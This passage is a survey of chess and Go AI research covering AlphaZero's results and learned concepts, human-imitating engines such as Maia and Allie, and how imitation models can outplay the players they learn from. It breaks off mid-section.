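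The team answered most of these objections in December 2018. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, with three hours per player and 15 extra seconds per move. According to ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last*, Stockfish ran on 44 cores, as in its championship, with tables of perfect endgame play and 32 gigabytes of memory instead of one. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

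AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong library of prepared openings, and it won matches that started from the opening positions used in the 2016 computer championship. It beat Stockfish even with a tenth of the thinking time. In shogi, it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo.

These tests leave little doubt that AlphaZero was the stronger chess program, but its lead was smaller than the first match had suggested. Its score of 64 out of 100 in that match implies a lead of 100 Elo points, while its 574.5 out of 1,000 in the longer match implies 52. The hardware was also hard to compare, since Stockfish couldn't use AlphaZero's chips. Later evidence came from volunteers outside DeepMind, who rebuilt AlphaZero as the open-source program Lc0, which was still competing at the top of computer chess in 2023.

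### What self-play rediscovered in Go

AlphaGo Zero found many of the ideas that people teach, but in a different order. After three hours of training it concentrated on capturing stones, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours it played for territory and influence and handled the life and death of groups. By 70 hours its games involved several battles at once and complicated *ko* fights, in which the players take turns recapturing the same point.

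AlphaGo Zero learned the ladder, a zigzag chase, very late in training, although it is one of the first things human players learn and a teacher can explain it in a minute. The developers of the original AlphaGo had built ladders into its inputs. Silver and colleagues found the delay surprising and don't explain it. A weak network may have had trouble following such a long sequence far enough to see how it ended.

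Professional Go players know hundreds of *joseki*, standard sequences of moves in a corner. AlphaGo Zero discovered several of these and later abandoned some. After ten hours of training, it favoured a corner sequence that included a weak move. After 47 hours, it favoured the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also play, and it later came to prefer a new variation.

### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

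Strong play doesn't show whether a network represents a game as people do. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) examined the network's internals as it trained. They took positions from 100,000 human games and scored each one for concepts such as king safety and mobility, the freedom of the pieces to move. Most of the scores came from Stockfish 8, and the team wrote another 116 measures, such as whether one player could capture the other's queen.

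They then fed the positions to AlphaZero and recorded the activity in each layer of its network. For each concept, layer and stage of training, they fitted a *probe*, a simple weighted sum of that activity, to the concept's score and tested it on new positions. As controls, they fitted probes to the raw board and to random numbers, to check that a good fit reflected something the network had computed.

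The probes predicted many concepts well. After 64,000 training steps, probes from the tenth layer onwards accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall evaluation. Probes also detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network was doing a little lookahead before any search began. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, the version published in 2022, notes that nothing in the training rewarded human-like play or human-like concepts.

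AlphaZero learned chess concepts in roughly the order people do. Material, the total worth of each side's pieces, began to predict its value estimates at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000. By 128,000 steps, AlphaZero's values for each type of piece were close to those in chess books. Standard openings became common between 25,000 and 60,000 steps.

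Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, reached similar conclusions without seeing these results. He studied 100 games from each of three pairings between versions of AlphaZero. He said that the version at 16,000 training steps lost to the 32,000-step version because it misjudged material, and that the 32,000-step version lost to the 64,000-step version mainly because it misjudged king safety.

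However, a successful probe shows only that the network contains information about a concept in a form that is easy to read. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the network might be using something that tends to accompany the concept, or not using the information at all. They also tested only concepts that people already had, so the method could not have found ideas that were new to chess.

In recorded human chess games from before 1800, nearly everyone started by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players widened their choice over the following centuries. AlphaZero instead began with all 20 first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down during training. Separate training runs also came to prefer different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, an opening about 500 years old, two of four runs came to prefer the Berlin defence, at 93% and 89%, while the other two preferred a pawn move,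 at 89% and 86%. Chess theorists consider these replies about equally good. When several moves are equally good, self-play can settle on any of them, which does no harm in chess because the two players don't need to coordinate.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that people did not already have. They started with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move, rather than with human concepts.

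In each position, the search had selected one line of play over others. The team looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that separated the selected line from the rejected ones at every step, and treated it as a candidate concept. Most candidates were useless or already familiar, so the team applied two filters.

The first test was whether another network could learn the concept. The researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the test positions, and trained it on examples of the concept. A concept passed if the early version then improved on new examples, and did so faster than after training on random positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

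The second filter tested for novelty. The team ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and kept the concepts that they could reconstruct more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's positions than on the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The test is a rather indirect measure of what people know, because a strong player may understand an idea that seldom comes up in recorded games.

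In one example, White has a strong attack on the black king, and most players would continue by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to recover, but the team says it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Four grandmasters, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700, then tried to learn the concepts. They first solved puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives the scores.

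| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles in all three phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

All four grandmasters improved, but these percentages are based on very few puzzles. The grandmasters solved about 13 of 52 before the teaching and 24 of 52 after it, and the fourth grandmaster solved just one more than before. All four took the same course, so no comparison group practised on ordinary puzzles. The puzzles in the last phase may also have been easier. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the study measured whether the grandmasters could predict AlphaZero's moves, not whether they won more games.

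Their comments are in some ways better evidence. They called some of the ideas "something new" and "not natural", and could explain the point of a plan once they had seen it. In one position, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a small pawn move. The grandmaster had put the bishop straight on its natural square, and afterwards agreed that provoking the pawn first was clever. Human players know that trick well, but AlphaZero's follow-up was unusual. It sacrificed its queen for no immediate gain, and the sacrifice worked only because the pawn had moved.

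The teaching did not always work. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the teaching, then missed it in a later puzzle on the same concept, playing for space while behind in material. In the last phase, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suspect that the grandmasters understood the idea but still trusted more familiar strategies.

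## Maia and other models that play like humans of a given strength

Maia is a chess program trained to predict what a person of a given rating will play, mistakes included. Its network resembles AlphaZero's, but it learns from human games and isn't rewarded for good moves. Its developers wanted a realistic opponent for ordinary players and, eventually, a teacher. Chess engines had long been far too strong for either role, so people usually weakened them.

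### Why a weakened engine doesn't play like a weak player

The most common way to weaken an engine is to limit how far ahead it can search. Lichess does this with Stockfish for people who want to play against the computer. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether engines weakened this way play like humans. They took 10,000 Lichess games for each of nine 100-point rating bands, from the 1100s to the 1900s, with both players in the same band. They dropped each player's first five moves, which people often memorize, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. This left about 500,000 positions per band.

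A program that plays like people of a certain strength should match many of their moves, and a smaller share of weaker or stronger players' moves. Versions of Stockfish with depth limits from 1 to 15 did neither. They matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and all of them did best on the strongest players. The depth-15 version matched 1900-rated players about five percentage points more often than 1100-rated ones. The best way to predict a weak player's moves with Stockfish is therefore to use the strongest version available.

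Stockfish's accuracy at predicting human moves didn't fall steadily as its search got shallower. For 1900-rated players, the depth-15 version matched 41.1% of moves, the depth-5 version 35.4% and the depth-1 version 39.1%. *Introducing Maia* (2020), the Maia Chess project's own summary, compares weakened Stockfish to the normal program with a lot of noise mixed in. A depth limit causes unusual errors because the engine detects everything within its range and nothing beyond it, whereas a person may overlook a simple threat and then carry out a long plan.

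Another way to get a weaker player is to stop the self-play training of Leela Chess Zero (Leela, or Lc0) early. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested eight versions from different stages of training. The strongest matched up to 46% of human moves, more than any version of Stockfish, but accuracy hardly changed with the strength of the human players. One intermediate version matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. An early version doesn't play like a novice move by move, even though AlphaZero learned chess concepts in roughly the order people do.

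### The original Maia

Maia used a small version of AlphaZero's network. The team trained nine copies, each on 12 million Lichess games from one rating band. The networks learned to predict the next move and the winner. Maia plays the move with the highest probability under its policy, without search.

| Maia trained on players in the | Matched best | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|
| 1100s | 1200s | 50.8% |
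| 1300s | 1400s | 51.8% |
| 1500s | 1700s | 52.2% |
| 1700s | 1800s | 52.7% |
| 1900s | 1900s | 52.9% |

Maia's lowest accuracy was 46%, when the version trained on players rated in the 1900s predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. That equals the highest accuracy of any other engine in any rating band.

Each version also predicted moves most accurately for players in or near its own rating band. This shows that players of a given level share habits, including bad ones. If weaker players differed from stronger ones only in making more random blunders, which can't be predicted, all nine networks would have learned much the same policy and matched the strongest players best. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues give the example of a tempting but wrong pawn move that the Maia models predict people will stop playing at a rating of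 about 1500. Even when a player gave away a queen, Maia predicted the exact mistake more than 25% of the time.

The differences between levels are fairly small. Versions of Maia trained on players rated 200 points apart chose the same move in 77% to 79% of positions, and the 1100 and 1900 versions agreed in 65%.

Adding search made Maia less accurate at predicting human moves. With only 10 simulations of MCTS per move, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and further simulations made no difference. Giving the network the previous six moves by each player added about 3 points. Earlier moves reveal what the player was planning, even though in theory a chess player can ignore how a position arose.

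### Predicting blunders

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to blunder, but not which move the player would make. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They estimated that chance from how often Lichess players had won from positions with the same Stockfish evaluation.

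The test set held 9 million blunders and 9 million other moves, so random guessing would be right half the time. The network's accuracy was 67.7% when it was given only the board, and 71.7% when it was also given the players' ratings, the time left on the clocks and Stockfish's score for the position. A random forest, a simpler method, reached 63.0% with the same information.

These figures would look worse in a real game, because most moves aren't blunders. If one move in ten were a blunder and the network misclassified blunders and other moves at the same rate, it would flag about 33 of every 100 moves, and only about 7 of those would be blunders.

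Blunders were easier to predict for groups of players than for individuals. For positions that had come up more than ten times, a larger network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether over 10% of the players had blundered. Nearly all such positions come from the opening or the end of a game, so the result gives little evidence about the middle of a game.

### One network for all ratings

Training nine separate networks caused a problem for teaching, because the Maias might predict that players at one level would find the right move, players at the next would blunder, and players at the level above that would find it again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao et al., 2024) replaced them with a single network that receives the board and both players' ratings, sorted into 11 categories. In 27% of test positions, Maia-2 gave the correct move a steadily higher probability as the rating rose, compared with about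 1% for the original Maias. Changing the player's rating altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in at most 6%.

Maia-2 was also somewhat more accurate. On the original Maia test games, it averaged 53.25% across three groups of players, compared with 51.39% for the best single Maia. When trained only on the games available to the first Maia, it still reached 52.74%, so most of the gain didn't depend on newer data. However, the new design could learn from games between players of unequal strength, which the old one couldn't use.

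*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, which treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. Allie learned from 91 million blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes in total. Besides the next move, it predicts the winner and how long a person would think. It also resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human resigned, and in only 0.1% of the others.

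Allie runs search simulations in proportion to how long it predicts a person would think about the position, with the constant chosen to give an average of 50. Unlike the original Maia, Allie lost no accuracy from searching. It matched 55.7% of human moves without search and 55.9% with it, and search clearly helped above a rating of about 2300. Allie may differ from Maia here because its value estimates take the players' ratings into account, but neither study tested this. Other researchers have used a KL penalty to keep search close to human choices.

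*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, the newest Maia model. Maia-3's network handles each of the 64 squares separately and learns how they relate in the current position, for example along a rook's line of movement. Monroe and colleagues compared Maia-3 with earlier models on the 884,049 blitz positions that Allie's developers had used for testing.

| Model | Accuracy | Parameters |
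|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | 79 million |
| Allie with adaptive search | 55.9% | 355 million |
| Allie without search | 55.7% | 355 million |
| Smallest Maia-3 | 55.4% | 5 million |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million |
| Maia, version nearest the player's rating | 51.6% | 92 million across nine networks |

GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that nobody had designed for chess, beat both Maia and Maia-2 when given the moves so far as text.

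Maia-2's low score probably owes something to its lack of history. Tang and colleagues had left out the earlier positions because they believed these had little effect on human choices. Monroe and colleagues found that accuracy improved substantially when Maia-3 received the previous seven positions, and that going back further didn't help. (They list the original Maia as having no history either, but its developers report that it did.)

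Maia-2 was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on rapid games, which are slower than blitz. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) compared the two models on rapid games, which should have suited Maia-2, but Maia-3 still did better at every level. Its lead was 3.8 points for players rated 1500 to 1800 and 9.2 points for those rated 2500 to 2800.

### What limits accuracy

An accuracy of 57% should be judged against a maximum below 100%, because players with the same rating can choose different moves in the same position, and even one player may choose differently the second time. Suppose 100 people with the same rating face the same position, and 50 play move A, 30 play B and 20 play C. Even a model that estimated these proportions exactly could match only half of them, by predicting A. The highest possible accuracy is the share of players who choose the most popular move, averaged over all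 positions. Researchers can't measure this directly, because most positions occur only once.

Accuracy also depends only on the model's top move. If players choose moves A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, a model that predicts those probabilities scores the same as one that predicts 90%, 5% and 5%. This matters when a program samples its moves from the policy, because the second model would play B or C only 10% of the time instead of 50%.

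*Perplexity* takes into account the probabilities a model assigns to moves. A model has a perplexity of 4 if it is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely moves. Maia-2's perplexity was 4.07 and the best original Maia's was 4.67, so Maia-2 improved by more than its two-point gain in accuracy suggests.

A bigger network would probably help only a little. The full Maia-3 has nearly 16 times as many parameters as the smallest version but scores only 1.7 points higher. Zhang and colleagues found that doubling Allie's size had only a small effect, and concluded that the supply of human games was the main constraint. Some of the remaining error must come from differences between people with the same rating, which a model can learn only if its input identifies the player.

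### Does Maia-2 still represent what it fails to play?

Researchers can change Maia-2's rating setting without changing its weights, so they can compare weak and strong play within one network. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the weak setting removes information about the board from the network or only changes how the network uses it. The study collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered at its lowest setting but chose the best move once the rating was high enough.

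They defined 172 chess concepts that a computer can check on the board, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. For each concept they trained probes, simple tests of the kind McGrath and colleagues had used on AlphaZero. The probes identified the concepts with about 96% accuracy, varying by only about half a percentage point across the 11 rating settings. A probe trained at one setting also worked well at the others. When Maia-2 leaves its queen where the opponent can take it, the network still represents the threat to the queen.

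The design partly explains this. The first part of the network processes the board and does not take the players' ratings as input. The later layers add to its output instead of replacing it, so basic facts about the board can pass through the network at every rating setting.

In the second experiment, the team froze everything except the output layer, which turns the network's internal activity into move probabilities and holds 8.2% of its parameters. They retrained this layer separately for each of 71 concepts to choose the best move. On new positions of the same type, the network then chose the best move 82.8% of the time at ratings below 1200, up from 14.4%. The figure was still 80.0% when the retraining used only the network's activity at the highest setting. So the information needed to find the best move was present at the weak settings, in nearly the same form as at the strong ones.

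Jiao and colleagues also amplified internal features associated with the relevant concept, without changing the model's weights. This raised the share of best moves to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified randomly chosen features.

The 82.8% doesn't mean that Maia-2 has hidden strength as a player at its weakest setting, because each retrained layer dealt with a single concept, in positions chosen because Maia-2 already played the best move at a higher setting. A layer could do well by learning to respond whenever a queen was threatened. On positions involving other concepts, the retrained layers mostly did worse than the original.

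The 172 concepts also describe only the current board, not plans that take several moves. Tang and colleagues had earlier found that Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, a more complex judgement, was easier to read from Maia-2's activity at high rating settings than at low ones. Whether a player could capture the opponent's queen was equally easy to read at all settings. A low setting therefore keeps the simple facts but may weaken the network's representation of who is winning.

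Jiao and colleagues warn more generally from this result that a model's performance under one setting can understate its ability. They have shown this for Maia-2 and don't claim that language models told to act like novices work the same way.

### Copying one person

A rating doesn't show whether a player likes to attack or which openings they know. Researchers had already retrained Maia on individual players' games, but this improved its predictions only for people with about 5,000 recorded games. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that playing that many games takes about 1,000 hours and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have done it.

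Their own model, Maia4All, needs 20 games. It starts from Maia-2, which represents each rating category by a list of numbers that the network has learned. The training has two stages:

1. The team chose a varied set of players with long records, gave each a list of numbers of their own, and trained the whole network on their games. This made the network more responsive to differences between individuals.
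2. For a new player, a second network finds the most similar person in that set and copies their numbers as a starting point. Training on the new player's games then adjusts only those numbers.

With 20 games per player, move-prediction accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%. Tang and colleagues call this comparable to the earlier gains from 5,000 games, although Carlson puts those at four to five percentage points. Even the larger gain covers only a small part of the moves that can't be predicted from a player's rating alone.

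Carlson tried a similar method with Maia-3 and found that accounting for individual style helped most for weak players. It reduced the average penalty −ln p by 1.39% for players rated 1000 to 1250, compared with 0.28% for those rated 2250 to 2500. This may be because more moves look reasonable to weak players.

Famous players are harder to copy. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) fitted Maia-2 to 16 leading players, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov, but accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%. Maia-2's top category covers everyone rated above 2000, so the model had not learned to distinguish world champions from good club players.

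When the team added 100 simulations of search, accuracy fell to 26.3%, but their measure of style improved. The measure places every move on a two-dimensional map according to how it changes the board, then compares how the player's moves and the model's are spread over the map, without checking whether individual moves match. Search lowered the score from 0.141 to 0.101, where 0 means the two spreads are identical. Two samples of the same player's games scored 0.046 on average. Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that search may partly have smoothed the distribution without making it more like the player's. Even with a better style score, a program that picks the player's move only about a quarter of the time does not imitate that player convincingly.

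### Matching moves and matching strength

A model can match many of a group's moves and still be much stronger or weaker than the group. Anderson and colleagues say that each Maia model plays above the level it was trained on because always choosing the most likely move is like taking a committee vote, in which the members' individual mistakes cancel out.

The Maia bots' public ratings on Lichess only partly fit this. The bot maia1, trained on games by players rated in the 1100s, had a blitz rating of 1459, about 300 points above its band. In rapid games, maia5, trained on the 1500s, was rated 1662, about 100 points above its band, and maia9, trained on the 1900s, was rated 1751, about 200 points below its band. These are snapshots from different kinds of games, so they are only a rough guide, but the three bots' ratings were less than 300 points apart even though their training bands were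 800 points apart. A Lichess user who tested the same three versions on chess puzzles found even smaller differences, with performance ratings of 1336, 1362 and 1363.

Zhang and colleagues ran a more careful test by putting Maia and several versions of Allie on Lichess, where 2,412 people played 7,483 blitz games against them. They calculated each program's performance rating against opponents of each level, and measured the error as the distance between that rating and the opponents' average rating. A program that matched its opponents' strength at every level would have an error of zero.

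| Program | Against 1100-rated players | Against 2500-rated players | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, version nearest the opponent's rating | 1251 | 2138 | 146 |
| Allie, sampling from its policy | 1134 | 2136 | 127 |
| Allie set to 2500, always its top move | 1799 | 2260 | 328 |
| Allie with 50 simulations per move | 1180 | 2318 | 80 |
| Allie with adaptive search | 1196 | 2528 | 49 |

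Without search, the imitators were close to the strength of weaker players but far below experts. This was expected for Maia, since its strongest version learned from players rated in the 1900s. Maia scored better against experts than its training or public rating would suggest, perhaps because human players often do better than the Elo formula predicts against much stronger opponents, and Maia may too. Allie's training included expert games, so the same explanation doesn't apply to it. In the second row of the table, Allie was set to its opponent's rating but performed more than 350 points below 2500. Always choosing its top move helped, but it still performed 240 points below 2500.

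In that second row, Allie samples its moves at a temperature of 1, so a perfect copy would blunder as often as the people it imitates and be equally strong. The shortfall shows that Allie gives too much probability to moves that experts reject. This flaw has little effect on its move-matching score. Adaptive search raised accuracy by 0.2 points over all players, but raised performance against 2500-rated opponents by 392 points.

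A few bad moves are enough to cause such a gap. If an expert makes a losing mistake once in 100 moves and a model makes one three times in 100, the extra mistakes can lower accuracy by at most two percentage points. But over a 40-move game, the expert has a 33% chance of making at least one and the model has a 70% chance.

Allie's search used only a policy and value estimates learned from human games, so imitation plus search reached grandmaster strength in blitz without any self-play. The 49-point average covers players from beginners up, which suggests the same method can produce a fair opponent for almost anyone. However, players repeatedly complained in their comments that Allie blundered late in the game.

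### Why experts are hard to imitate

Experts choose moves partly by calculating what would happen after each one, and a network that predicts moves without this calculation may not reproduce their choices. Carlson tested this with a program called Matilda. It takes the 16 moves that Maia-3 considers most likely, has Stockfish score each one, and uses a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. The small network learns from human games how much weight to give the scores, so Matilda still predicts what a person will play.

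Matilda was hardly better than Maia-3 for players rated 2500 to 2800, but at 3000 and above it raised move-prediction accuracy from 61.1% to 68.2%. The engine scores helped most when Maia-3's top prediction had a tactical flaw and the player played the engine's top move instead. Players at this level avoided such flawed moves 83% of the time.

One of two other possible explanations is that Maia-3 had seen relatively few games by top players, because its training gave everyone rated above 2600 the same share as a single 100-point band. But more data doesn't seem to help much, since a version of Matilda trained on the same expert games without engine scores improved on Maia-3's average penalty by only about 0.5%.

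Cheating is a more awkward possibility, since players who secretly use an engine play its moves. Known bots and accounts that Lichess had flagged supplied 76% to 98% of the data from players rated above 3000 before Carlson removed them. Some undetected cheats may remain.

KataGo, an open-source Go program trained by self-play, also has a network that imitates people, which its developer, David Wu, released in 2024. The network predicts the moves of amateurs of a given rank or professionals of a given period, and KataGo can combine it with its own search to play strongly in a human style. Carlson gave a version of Matilda this network's predictions and KataGo's evaluations of the candidate moves.

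The evaluations made no real difference when predicting strong amateurs' moves. They reduced the average penalty by 1.8% for professionals in 2014–15 and by 2.2% for professionals in 2025, a difference within the margin of error. Professionals in 2014–15 had no superhuman program to consult or learn from, so neither cheating nor engine study can explain why search helped predict their moves. The improvement was much smaller than in chess, but Carlson had only about 40,000 professional moves to train on, and Wu's network already suited professionals better than Maia-3 suited players rated above 3000.

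## When an imitator plays better than the players it copied

A model trained only to predict people's moves can play better than all of them. Nothing in its training rewards winning, so the improvement has to come from how it combines many players' choices. Maia's developers compared its top choice to a committee vote. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out in *Transcendence* when such a vote beats the committee's best member, and tested the idea on models that learned chess only from weak players.

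### Why an exact copy is only average

Suppose k players supplied the training games, and each was equally likely to supply the move in any given position. Player i chooses move a in position s with probability fᵢ(a|s). With unlimited data, an imitator that minimises the penalty −ln p ends up with the average of the players' policies:

f̄(a|s) = (1/k) × Σ fᵢ(a|s).

Each move earns a reward, such as the chance of winning after it, and R(f) is the average reward of policy f over a set of test positions. Zhang and colleagues use *transcendence* to mean that a model's R is higher than that of the best player it learned from, not just the average player.

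An exact copy can't do this at a temperature of 1. Sampling from the average policy amounts to picking one of the players at random for each move, so

R(f̄) = (1/k) × Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ).

If three players score 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, an imitator of all three scores 0.55. More games and a bigger network only bring it closer to that score.

### How a low temperature turns copying into voting

At a temperature near zero, the model always plays the most common choice, even if fewer than half the players made it.

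Whether choosing the most common move helps depends on how the players' mistakes are distributed. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in one position and the other 60% are spread evenly over six errors. Each error gets 10%, so the best move wins the vote. In another position, 35% find the best move but 45% make the same mistake, so the mistake wins.

| | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
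| Scattered errors: model plays the best move | 40% | 73% | 100% |
| Shared trap: model plays the best move | 35% | 37% | 0% |
| Shared trap: model falls into the trap | 45% | 60% | 100% |

More games from the same players wouldn't help with the trap, because the model would only learn the 35% and the 45% more exactly.

To beat every player it copied, the model needs players who make mistakes in different positions. If the same 40% of players found the best move in every position, they would already be perfect, and the model could only equal them, even if the other players' errors were scattered. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low temperature is enough to outplay them all in two simple cases. In the first, the model copies a single player who knows the best move but sometimes moves at random. In the second, it copies a group of specialists, each of whom plays perfectly in some positions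 and randomly in the rest.

### Chess models trained on weak players

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter models, called ChessFormer, on 2023 Lichess games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. (Chessformer, the 2026 architecture behind Maia-3, is unrelated.) Each model receives a game as a string of characters and predicts what comes next, without being given the board or the rules. In the tests, a model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

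Each model played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They beat their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not beat its cap at any temperature.

A player rated 500 points above another has an expected score of about 95%, so the model capped at 1000 was apparently far better than anyone it had learned from. The team estimated Stockfish's Lichess ratings indirectly, from its games against Maia bots rather than people, so the ratings could be off by a fair amount, but probably not by 500 points.

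To find where the improvement came from, the team took 100 games by the model capped at 1000 and compared each move it played with 100 moves sampled from the same policy at a temperature of 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. Most of this came from large gains in a few positions, which fits the idea that voting removes occasional blunders. The model still chose Stockfish's top move only 30% of the time, up from 23%.

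The vote is mostly implicit because almost every position after about move 15 is new. The network has to combine what people did in similar positions, and the proofs don't cover how well it does that.

### Why the strongest ChessFormer did not improve

Zhang and colleagues think the model capped at 1500 had too little variety to learn from. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. The 2000-rated player presumably knows things that the weaker players don't and that a vote among them wouldn't reveal.

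As evidence, the researchers measured how widely players' choices varied in about 3,000 common positions. The variation was largest in the games capped at a rating of 1000 and smallest in those capped at 1500. This supports the explanation only weakly. There are just three groups of players, and positions that recur often enough to measure come mostly from the opening and the endgame. Wide variation also doesn't show that the best move is the most popular.

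A later comparison makes it less likely that 1500 is near the limit for a small model playing without a board, whatever it learns from. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) played a new imitation model against the 1500-capped ChessFormer and Chess-GPT, which is the same size and also reads games as characters. The new model was 363 Elo points stronger than ChessFormer but only 166 points stronger than Chess-GPT. A network of this kind can therefore do better than ChessFormer did, though ChessFormer and Chess-GPT may differ in more than their training games.

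An imitator that surpasses weak players can still fall far short of strong ones. Badanin trained copies of 14 leading players, including Fischer and Kasparov, by continuing to train one model on each player's games. All 14 copies stayed within 40 rating points of the original model. The copy of Hikaru Nakamura moved furthest towards its player's choices and lost the most strength, falling from 1890 to 1850. As with Maia-3's predictions of expert moves, the lack of search is probably part of the problem.

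### Denoising, selection and generalization

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls voting *skill denoising* and describes two other ways for an imitator to surpass its sources, *skill selection* and *skill generalization*. The paper tests all three on language models trained on text by simulated experts, who wrote about a network of invented facts and got some of them wrong.

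In the denoising test, every expert knew a random share of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but was about as accurate as a single expert at a temperature of 1.

Skill selection relies on people contributing more on subjects they know. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of position and two players, each always right in a different kind and always wrong in the other, so each is right half the time overall. If each supplies 90% of the examples in the kind they understand, an exact copy is right 90% of the time, even at a temperature of 1. The earlier proof doesn't cover this case because it assumed that every player was equally likely to supply the move in every position. Selection also works when non-experts share a misconception, as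 long as experts supply enough of the examples. In one test, each expert knew 1% of the facts, and the model's answers were almost all correct when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew.

In chess, selection probably helps less, since players have to move whether or not they understand the position. But players choose their openings, so most examples of an unusual opening may come from people who have studied it.

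In skill generalization, a model combines facts that no single expert knows together. For example, one expert might know who wrote a book and another where that writer was born, and the model has to say where the book's author was born. The model got 34% of such questions right, and over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step. A simple guessing method got 20%.

Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out *skill discovery*, which means finding something the experts didn't know and that doesn't follow from combining what they did know. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. AlphaGo's move 37 shows the difference, because the imitation policy gave it so little probability that lowering the temperature would only have made it rarer.

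### Copying a superhuman teacher

The skill of human players is part of what limits an imitator trained on their games. The same kind of training produces a much stronger player when the teacher is a superhuman engine.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move, ignoring which moves the players had chosen. Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second on each move, producing 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. The researchers then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. The network evaluates every legal move and plays the one it rates highest, without looking further ahead.

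The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, are more cautious about such labels, because online blitz ratings are much higher than over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested these networks in long games. The same network was rated 2299 in a tournament between programs. The two ratings come from different pools of players, so they aren't directly comparable, but Ruoss and colleagues also suspect that programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more reliably than people do.

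The student still played well below the level of its teacher, Stockfish, which was rated 2711 in the same tournament. With that gap, the student would be expected to score about 9% against Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues write that their method needs a strong teacher and is unlikely to produce a student that significantly outperforms it.

In a smaller experiment with equal numbers of training examples, networks that learned Stockfish's evaluations were about 250 Elo points stronger than one that learned only its preferred moves. A preferred move doesn't show whether the alternatives are nearly as good or lose immediately. This may be another reason the copies of champions gained so little, since game records contain only the moves played.

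According to Ruoss and colleagues, Stockfish's evaluation network learned from the estimates of an earlier Stockfish that used human rules of thumb about chess. Search then made the network's evaluations far more useful. The imitator gained much of the resulting strength by copying Stockfish, but Stockfish had to develop that strength first.

### A student stronger than the network that taught it

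Monroe and colleagues trained Leela-CF, a network with 191 million parameters, on the games of Leela Chess Zero, which had learned by self-play. Leela Chess Zero played these games against itself, searching 600 positions per move. Like AlphaZero's network, Leela-CF learned to predict the winner and the share of the search spent on each move.

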